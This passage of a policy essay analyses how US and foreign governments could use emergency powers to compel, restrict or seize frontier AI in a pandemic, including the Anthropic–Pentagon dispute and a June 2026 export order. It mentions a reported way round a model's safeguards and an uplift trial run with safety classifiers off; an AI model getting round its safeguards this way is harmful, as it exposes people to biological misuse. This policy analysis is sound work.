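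Anthropic refused, and the government seems never to have issued a DPA order. On the day of the deadline, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Officials who had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude were now forbidding its use. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that it is hard to call a product both a security risk and so essential that the government must compel its supply.

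Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In April an appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, although another judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude, as NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reported. The final rulings also went in different directions:

- **California, 27 August.** A federal district court set aside the designation under a defence procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Honest enforcement of a contract did not fit that definition. Judge Rita Lin also found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them.
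- **Washington, D.C., 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing national security tasks. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

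The Washington ruling left the Pentagon's ban in force but did not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported that the California court had granted a permanent injunction and that nothing further had happened in that case. Anthropic said it was considering further review of the Washington decision.

Neither court decided whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The Washington decision may help a developer fighting a future DPA order. In winning that case, the government relied on the fact that Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude's design. If the restrictions are part of the design, removing them would change the product, and officials could not easily claim they wanted the same product on new terms.

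The Pentagon also had other suppliers, so it could drop Anthropic. A health department whose scientists depended on one company's model in the middle of a pandemic would hurt itself by banning it, and would have more reason to issue the DPA order that Hegseth only threatened. As Rozenshtein observed, Hegseth's threat only had to be credible enough to make the company give in, even if it would not hold up in court. Such threats do not always work, since Anthropic refused despite facing the loss of a $200 million contract.

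### Retraining a model to remove its safeguards

If the refusals are in the weights, the government would have to ask the developer to retrain the model. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker noted that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make, but he thought Congress should have written this power into the Act if it had intended it. The regulations let a company refuse such contracts by default, but Bullock and colleagues point out that a president could bypass them with an executive order. The courts would then have to decide whether the Act grants this power, as Baker questioned.

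The government could argue that retraining a model counts as a service under the DPA, because the statute's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that judges would accept this argument, since they have recently been suspicious of broad claims based on ambiguous statutes.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because Congress had chosen not to give the government the power it sought. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their other work but gives no power over production. The DPA does give that power, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. But its demand, like the FBI's, would make a company's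 engineers build something that defeats their own product's protections.

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment. On this view, a developer's choices about how a model should behave are editorial choices, like a newspaper's, and the government cannot make a company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic decisions about what to show users count as protected expression, but several justices were unsure how far that protection extends. The Washington appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim in September, but that claim was about retaliation, and the government had not ordered any retraining.

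The argument seems weaker in a pandemic than in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic had publicly objected on principle to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A developer that blocks questions about pathogens usually does so to keep the answers from dangerous people, which is a judgement about risk more than a statement of values. If the retrained model stayed inside a government laboratory, few people would think it expressed the company's opinions. A court might still hesitate to make engineers do the work, but probably for the statutory reasons.

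A developer that ignored such an order would face criminal penalties. Bullock expected that Anthropic would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Retraining could take longer, so the developer would have a fair chance of getting a ruling before handing anything over. A company ordered to hand over a finished file would have much less time.

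### Handing over the weights

A government with a copy of a model's weights could remove the model's safeguards and keep using it after the developer objected, but the DPA is a poor tool for getting that copy. The government could place a rated order for one, but a closed developer does not sell its weights, and the regulations let companies refuse to supply things they make only for their own use. Officials might reply that the president may allocate materials, and that the Act's definition of "materials" covers products and related technical information. But a permanent transfer looks very much like requisition, which the DPA no longer allows. If a court did allow the transfer, the government would probably owe compensation for a trade secret.

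The developer could also offer a less drastic option, letting the government run the model in its own secure systems without owning it. Anthropic put its models on classified networks under an ordinary contract. Judges would want to know why a similar arrangement was not enough. The government's best answer would be that it did not trust the company, either because the company had threatened to withdraw the model or because investigators suspected its staff of involvement in an attack. If staff were suspected, prosecutors could seek a search warrant, which would let them gather evidence but not use the model for research.

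Even if the government had the weights, it would need people who knew how to work with them. Bullock and colleagues note that the DPA lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay more, and provides for a reserve of executives who would join the government in an emergency. No unit of that reserve is active, and it has a bad record because of underfunding and poor management.

### Stopping a training run

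Officials who feared that the next model would make attacks easier might want to halt its training. The DPA does not plainly authorize this, but allocation could have the same effect. If the government took all 100,000 chips in the earlier example for 90 days, the run could not start until the order ended and would finish on day 180 instead of day 90. Taking a fifth of the chips for the same period would delay the run by 18 days.

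If an order has no end date, the delay grows much faster than the government's share of the chips. A training run takes 1/(1 − s) times as long, where s is that share. A 90-day run would take 180 days at 50% and 900 days at 90%, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. At 100%, the run would never finish. If officials allocated all suitable clusters to the government and renewed the order indefinitely, they would in effect ban training outside a government project.

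Bullock and colleagues describe two ways the government could use Title I to create a limited licensing system. It could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order companies that did not meet them to prioritize other work over developing dangerous models. They call this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act and think it unlikely. They also conclude that existing laws could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI.

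One problem with a lasting ban on this basis is that a single order would not be enough. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, enough to fill twelve H100 clusters of this size. The government's orders would have to cover nearly all the large clusters in the country, and developers could still rent machines abroad unless it stopped them by other means.

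The larger problem is that a court would ask what the government was doing with the chips. If it needed them for vaccine research, the halt in training would be a side effect, and the order would be fairly safe from challenge while the need lasted. But it is hard to imagine health research occupying every large cluster in the United States for months. If the chips stood idle, or if only a government AI project could use them, the order would look like a licensing law that Congress had not passed. Allocation can therefore probably delay a training run, but it is a weak basis for a permanent ban.

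The government would have a better argument after an AI-assisted attack. Preventing another attack is itself part of national defence under the Act, so officials could justify a halt without falsely claiming to need the machines. A halt of a few weeks while investigators worked out what the model had contributed might well survive in court. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum also considers other laws that might apply. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act punishes people who knowingly develop biological agents as weapons, which would cover the attacker but hardly a developer whose model had answered the attacker's questions. The Communications Act of 1934 might let the president shut down computers in a national emergency, but Bullock and colleagues think a president is unlikely to use it this way.

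The government could also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the DPA in which competing developers paused training or limited how fast their training runs grew. Developers facing public anger after an attack might prefer this to separate orders, especially if each feared that a rival would keep training while it paused.

### The export order of June 2026

The government has already used export controls to stop the release of a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the directive that led the company to switch both models off. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which required a licence for any access by foreign nationals, applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

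The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Neither depends on a declared emergency. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence by writing to a company when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get the company's product. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.

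The weakest point in the government's case was its claim that using a model is an export. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered nearly every foreign national.

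The government had two possible replies. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own system on the answers, a method called distillation, so access might eventually give away the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also suggests that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. The Harvard essay argues that neither reply is convincing for this order, which targeted the models as a whole and named no such item.

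Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a dangerous way round Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later said that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, and that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the evidence and asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

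The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June a second letter allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. In that letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick warned that he could change the list of approved users "at any time". He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but the withdrawal left little for a court to stop.

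By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. So without using the DPA, the government obtained much of what the first three demands would give it. Anthropic says some of this continued earlier cooperation, and it had already supported a legal power to block unsafe models. But while it negotiated, an official could keep its newest models off the market.

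Export controls would be an obvious choice after an AI-assisted attack, because they take effect within hours and the government has used them before. They might fit better than they did in June. The Commerce Department already controls many dangerous pathogens and the technology for producing them, and a separate rule covers exports that might contribute to biological weapons. A model's answer containing working instructions for making a virus would be closer to controlled technology than anything officials described in Anthropic's case, although information that is already public is generally exempt.

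But export law cannot directly stop a company from training a model or serving Americans. It could slow training by keeping foreign researchers away from the weights. The June order led to a complete shutdown of the models only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A developer with a reliable check could keep serving citizens and permanent residents, including any attacker among them.

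## Why a government would, or would not, take control of AI in a pandemic

Officials fighting a pandemic would weigh what AI could do for them against the difficulty of taking control of it. If they wanted AI to help develop countermeasures, companies would sell them most of what they needed, and the slowest parts of making a vaccine aren't done on computers. Officials would have a much stronger motive to act after an AI-assisted attack, but they would mainly want to cut off access to dangerous models, which does not require running the companies that make them.

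### What AI could speed up

Scientists use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, which helps them choose a vaccine's target or find a molecule that might block a virus. Language models can read thousands of papers, write analysis code and draft trial documents. Health officials could also use them to forecast demand for hospital beds or spot a supplier about to run short.

But designing the vaccine was the quickest part of the COVID-19 response, which weakens the case for taking over data centres to design one. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settled on the genetic sequence for their vaccine. Making and testing it took most of the year.

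| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From published genome to final vaccine sequence | 11 January to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch, up to the first injection of a volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparation for the main trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial and the regulator's review | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

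If a computer had designed the vaccine instantly, Americans would have had it two days sooner, a saving of less than 1%.

Much of the main trial consisted of waiting for volunteers to catch the virus. About 30,000 people took part, and half of them received a placebo. By the final count, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and 11 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of about 94% (1 − 11/185). The length of such a trial depends roughly on how fast cases build up in the placebo group:

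months of waiting = cases needed ÷ (people on the placebo × share who fall ill each month)

If a trial has 15,000 people on the placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month, it takes two months to reach the 150 cases it needs. More computing power doesn't directly change any of these numbers. Researchers could still use a good forecast to choose places where infections are about to rise. If 1% of the placebo group fell ill each month, the trial would take one month.

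Trials mattered just as much for drugs. In June 2020 British researchers running a very large trial in ordinary hospitals found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, cut deaths among the sickest patients. Pfizer's chemists first made the main ingredient of the antiviral pill Paxlovid in July 2020, and American regulators authorised the pill 17 months later.

Moderna's two-day design time is a little misleading, however, because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. They knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. With an unfamiliar pathogen, design could take months or fail altogether, as it has for four decades with HIV. AI would probably help most in such cases.

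The AI systems of 2026 could also shorten some of the later stages. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading language models already beat experts on tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. If such models had halved the 63 days before the first injection and the 133 days before the main trial, the vaccine would have arrived 98 days earlier, in September 2020. The halving is only an assumption, but it suggests that the larger gains lie in these later stages. Those gains would depend on how well factories, hospitals and regulators used AI, which a government cannot improve by seizing chips.

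Policy decisions, more than science, caused some of the worst delays of 2020. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed forecasts about advanced AI, described several in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was failing. European governments haggled over vaccine prices and, on Shulman's estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He thought Operation Warp Speed should have been at least ten times bigger. Officials could also have saved months with challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

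Shulman believed that trustworthy AI advisers could have exposed these mistakes as they happened and made it politically safer to correct them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge, and that a president's opponents could ask the same adviser how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that some people forecast such things better than others, so there is room for improvement.

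If a government most needs advice from an AI system, taking control of the system could defeat the purpose by making the public distrust that advice. Shulman thought the public would trust such a system only if people trusted by rival factions had helped to build or audit it. Voters who already doubted the health department would be unlikely to trust a model it ran.

### Why officials might want the machines anyway

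A government could have good reason to want more computing power even if it isn't the main bottleneck. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion, or about $14 billion a day if spread evenly over two years. Renting 20,000 chips for 90 days, as in the earlier training-run example, would cost about $86 million. If using them gave even a 1% chance of ending the pandemic one day sooner, the expected benefit would be about $140 million, so the government should rent them.

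The same arithmetic is also a reason to pay for the machines. A government that values a day at $14 billion can outbid almost any other customer, and a cloud company that gets a good price has no reason to resist. Compulsion would help mainly if the company had already promised all its machines to other customers. Even then, the company might welcome a rated order for the legal protection it brings.

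Officials might also use their powers for a more ordinary reason. If hospitals and government agencies relied on a developer's models for daily work, and millions of people stuck at home started using them more, the service could slow down when doctors needed it most. The government would then want its requests answered first, and for that it would need only priority access.

The case for directing a company's work is harder to make. Officials would have to believe that the company could build something useful against the disease, that it would not do so for money, and that its engineers would do good work under orders. All three together seem unlikely for countermeasures, given that most large manufacturers competed to help in 2020.

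### Restriction after an AI-assisted attack

If officials suspected that an AI system had helped someone make the pathogen, they would worry more about a second attack by the same route than about buying more of the system's services. A 1% chance of preventing another $10 trillion loss is worth $100 billion in expectation, so they could justify an expensive shutdown long before they were sure that the model was to blame. They would also have a political reason to shut it down, because voters might well forgive a president who switched off a model needlessly for a month, but not one who left a suspect model online and then faced another outbreak.

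The government might not have to order much. In June 2026 Anthropic went further than the export directive required, and a developer that feared it had contributed to a massacre would probably withdraw its model without being ordered to. Officials would still want to confirm the withdrawal, preserve the developer's records and keep the weights from leaking. They would also have to deal with rival developers that had not withdrawn models with the same capabilities.

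Attribution would complicate all of this, because investigators would have to find out who released the pathogen, and then whether the attacker had learned anything important from a model. The FBI took more than eight years to close its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, and the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. A developer that hosts its own model may have records of what a suspect asked, which could speed up the investigation considerably. But the records might show only a few textbook questions, or a user nobody can identify.

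Governments do not always impose restrictions quickly on suspicion alone. Many officials suspected early on that COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory, yet President Trump did not order new limits on federal funding for the riskiest virus experiments until May 2025. Those experiments had defenders in the health agencies and few customers elsewhere. A famous AI product would attract far more attention, and an official could suspend it more easily than a research field spread across many countries.

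Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest problem. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a developer's tests show that a new model could help people make biological weapons. The engineers add safeguards, and the company's scientists disagree about whether these will hold. The executives side with the scientists who think they will, and publish the weights. Within a few months, someone finds an inexpensive way to get around the safeguards. The government then has no good options, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

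Taking control of the developer would accomplish little once a model's weights have been released. Officials could make American websites remove the model and forbid the company to publish its successor, but an attacker could keep running a private copy that produces no records for investigators. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American order would not bind. For these reasons, Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention, such as requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release its weights.

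A frightened government would be tempted to act against the companies it can reach, which are mostly those that keep their weights private and monitor their users. If it shut down hosted models and left equally capable open ones in circulation, it would drive attackers towards models without safeguards. Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, might be a better target for emergency rules, because an attacker would probably need to buy materials whichever model they used.

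### Evidence on AI and biological weapons

The plausibility of the attack case depends on whether AI gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. According to Wasil and colleagues, Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. The best public test of this concern to use real laboratory work supports it only weakly, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

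Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Everyone could use the internet, but only one group, of 77 people, could also use language models. These were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone, without protocols or teachers, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

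The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

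There were signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

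Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It also tested beginners working alone for two months, while a real attacker might have training, colleagues and more time. The models it used are now more than a year out of date. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping people create novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and no published laboratory trial has yet tested novices with models of that generation.

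The two findings are compatible, because people who already have laboratories and practical skills can make more use of good advice than a student with no lab experience. For governments, that makes a trained group with AI help a more credible threat than a lone beginner. More hopefully, vaccine scientists can also make good use of AI advice, because they have laboratories and practical skills too.

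To learn how dangerous a new model is, officials would have to rely heavily on its developer, which runs most of the tests and sees the results first. Officials therefore have a strong reason to demand reports from developers or place inspectors inside the companies before an attack occurs. Wasil and colleagues recommended resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, regular interviews with developers' staff, and emergency drills.

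### What COVID-19 suggests about the state's reaction

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) bases its forecast of Washington's eventual response to AI on early 2020. Through February, the government did very little about COVID-19. A few weeks later, much of the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. Aschenbrenner expected the response to AI to follow the same course, with years of neglect and then a sudden, enormous mobilisation once the danger was impossible to ignore.

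Aschenbrenner expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", "as with Covid". He also recalled the slow start of the atomic bomb project, when the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research. He thought the result for AI would probably look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture that developers and cloud companies joined more or less voluntarily. Dubach nevertheless calls the plan the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history in a May 2026 blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

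Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew a gloomier lesson in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). Many people hoped that if AI advanced gradually, institutions would have time to learn from smaller problems, notice warnings and agree on what to do. Krakovna pointed out that governments had these advantages before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, but failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China and did not use it to stock up on protective equipment. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu.

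Krakovna was writing in the first months of the pandemic, before any vaccine had succeeded. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post on the same question, criticizes such comparisons in general on these grounds. But some later evidence supports her. According to a follow-up comment on her post, Britain put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. The comment adds that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, so they can learn from practice.

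Shulman agreed that governments had failed badly in 2020, but thought better information could have changed the outcome. He also expected political support for strong measures on AI to grow once there was clear evidence of what it could do. That puts him fairly close to Aschenbrenner on timing. In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, Leicht doubted that the government would respond decisively when it mattered.

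Aschenbrenner and Krakovna both expect the state to act late, and they differ mainly on whether it can then act effectively. COVID-19 gives each some support, since Congress spent money very fast while agencies struggled to distribute masks and tests. But the mobilisation of 2020 consisted mainly of spending and stay-at-home orders, and the government did little to compel large companies. Early 2020 is therefore good evidence that the US government can change its mind about a danger within weeks, but not that it would then take over the companies involved.

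An AI-assisted attack would come closest to causing the sudden alarm that Aschenbrenner had in mind, because the deaths would show everyone at once that AI is dangerous. In the countermeasure case, the public would fear the disease, and AI would be one of several things that might help, so officials would have little reason to see private control of AI as the problem.

### A state too busy to take over

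A severe pandemic would also leave the government short of the staff it needs for a takeover. In 2020, FEMA and the health department had too few people who knew the Defense Production Act. In a worse outbreak, many officials would be ill or caring for relatives. The people able to supervise an AI developer would be needed for hospitals, borders and supply chains, and the government would have to compete with the developers to hire more.

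This would affect some degrees of control much more than others. A handful of lawyers can write a letter that suspends a model, and a few contracting officers can buy computing time. Running a frontier developer would take hundreds of specialists, most of whom already work for the company and could resign. An overstretched state would therefore tend to choose controls that need few staff, including some very blunt ones, and might depend more on the companies' cooperation than it did before the outbreak.

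### Emergency as a pretext

A government might also use a pandemic as a pretext for taking control of AI. It could demand unrestricted access to a model for vaccine research and then use the model for surveillance, or threaten a critic's company with an order that had little to do with the disease.

A president determined to act would hardly need a pandemic, though. *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 essay in The New Republic, argued that the president could declare a national emergency over AI itself and then put non-voting government directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, with the right to see every internal document about AI development. The essay relied on the president's war powers and even suggested that a president might ignore an adverse Supreme Court ruling. It also claimed that the DPA lets the government requisition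 any technology with a military use, but the Act no longer contains that power.

People accept orders during a deadly outbreak that they would resist in normal times, so a pandemic would make state control of AI easier to impose. The clearest sign that a government was using the pandemic as a pretext would be an order that did not fit the threat from the disease. For example, an order that covered one disfavoured developer but left similar models unrestricted would be hard to explain as a health measure.

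### Washington's record in 2026

President Trump showed interest in the government owning part of the AI industry well before any new pandemic. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described this as an endorsement of the case for public ownership that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made days earlier. Trump was under pressure from his own supporters, who worried about jobs and about a few technologists holding too much power.

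That same week, Fortune reported, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned Congress that AI was making biological weapons too easy to design and create. Their warning had little to do with Trump's talk of partnership, which was about who should benefit from AI. Minority stakes would not keep a dangerous model away from an attacker, so a pandemic would probably strengthen demand for safeguards more than for stakes in AI companies.

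Senior officials disagreed about whether the government should own stakes in AI companies. Asked about this on 16 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "I hope not", BOL News reported. He did not want the government "in the middle" of some of the country's largest businesses, although the administration had already taken 10% of Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel. Michael also opposed new rules on AI before release and suggested that companies could pause some work voluntarily. His reluctance to own companies did not extend to giving them orders, since his own department had threatened Anthropic with the DPA seven months earlier.

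The administration's main agreement with the industry was also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls and outside auditors. The accord gives the government no power to stop a release or take over computers. This suggests that the administration prefers voluntary commitments to licensing when it has time to choose.

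In November the White House intervened much more directly in a private company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the board himself about bringing Huang back. Nvidia acknowledged receiving input from senior levels of government.

Another claim about this episode is disputed. The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* relays a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, considered using the DPA as leverage. According to the report, the Pentagon could have forced Nvidia to shift more of its production to military work. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* says this would have limited Nvidia's ability to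 sell its products at a profit. Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law* reports that a Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened". It is unclear whether the idea reached the president, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened.

Even if the report is accurate, the plan might not have survived a legal challenge. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the DPA does not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts, and that export controls would have been more effective. Nobody disputes that the president personally lobbied a private board over its choice of chief executive, when there was no pandemic and without invoking any emergency law. In a pandemic that was killing thousands of people, he would have a far better reason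 to call an AI company's directors, and they would find it harder to refuse.

Congress may become less willing to help the administration. Elizabeth Warren, who called Huang's reinstatement "reckless", is due to take over the Senate Banking Committee, which handles renewals of the DPA. If a pandemic began in 2027, the administration might have to ask her committee for wider powers over the same companies.

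## Emergency powers in China, Europe and the chip supply chain

Several governments have broader powers to take property in an emergency than the United States, where the Defense Production Act (DPA) no longer allows requisition, but few of them have a frontier AI developer to use those powers on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Other governments could usually seize only the local part of a system that a foreign company runs from abroad. China has both the powers and the companies, but it may be able to control those companies without a pandemic.

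### China

China's Emergency Response Law of 2007, revised in 2024, covers public health emergencies as well as natural disasters and accidents. It lets governments from the county level upwards requisition equipment, premises, vehicles and other property, which would easily include a data centre. They must compensate the owners and return the property when they no longer need it. They can also require companies to produce and supply essential goods.

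China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further. Once the standing committee of the national legislature decides on mobilisation, the state can requisition civilian resources and take special control of whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks. Mobilisation requires a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. A natural outbreak would not normally qualify, but a biological attack might.

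During COVID-19, local governments in China mostly requisitioned buildings and medical supplies. Wuhan turned stadiums and exhibition halls into 16 temporary hospitals with about 13,000 beds. In February 2020, Guangzhou and Shenzhen authorised officials to requisition private buildings, vehicles and equipment. That month, the city of Dali seized 598 boxes of masks on their way to Chongqing, which was also short of masks. Higher authorities made Dali return them and punished the officials responsible. They would probably respond the same way if a local government seized a computing cluster of national importance.

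Technology companies helped without any such seizure. Alibaba and Tencent worked with local governments on health codes, which were phone apps that rated each user's infection risk and determined who could enter public places. Alibaba's version started in Hangzhou in February 2020 and spread to about 200 cities within weeks. Alibaba's cloud division also offered researchers free computing for work on drugs and vaccines.

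The state has many ways to secure this kind of cooperation in normal times. The Cairo Review calls the result "state steering" and lists tools including model registration, data rules, government purchasing, allocation of compute and informal guidance through Communist Party channels. A company that needs official approval to release its next model has good reason to agree when officials ask for computing time. The state also has a direct say in some companies' decisions. For example, a state-backed fund holds a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, which came with a board seat.

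Beijing also has reasons not to seize its developers. These companies depend on sought-after engineers, commercial customers and enough freedom to experiment, and a state-run laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to chips. The Cairo Review argues that a model's role in a biological incident could push Beijing towards harsher measures, but predicts tighter licensing and mandatory government access before any formal takeover. The argument's first two premises, that emergency powers exist and that they reach AI, are therefore easy to accept in China. The distinction between a contract and a command is much less clear there, and a pandemic would mostly speed up a process already under way.

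### The United Kingdom

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The wording on property does not exclude data centres or model weights.

The Act limits these powers mainly through conditions and deadlines. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the regulations must be proportionate to the emergency. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

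Ministers did not use these powers against COVID-19. They introduced a separate Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, said the government had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the 2004 Act. A parliamentary committee later disagreed, saying ministers could have used the 2004 Act at least as a stopgap. The new Act was more convenient for ministers because it lasted for two years, with a parliamentary vote every six months. Ministers made the lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law.

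The Coronavirus Act was mild towards companies. For example, it let ministers demand information from food suppliers that had refused to provide it voluntarily. But how quickly it passed matters more for AI than what it contained. A British government with a parliamentary majority can obtain new powers over AI companies within a week, so gaps in existing law would protect those companies less than similar gaps would in the United States.

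### The European Union

The European Union has two sets of emergency rules that could apply in a pandemic. A 2022 regulation on medical countermeasures lets the Council, which represents the member governments, activate special powers for up to six months at a time. The European Commission can then monitor supplies, buy countermeasures for the member states and fund urgent research. It can also call on vaccine factories that it pays to stand ready. Contracts announced in 2023 reserved capacity for up to 325 million doses a year, at about €160 million annually.

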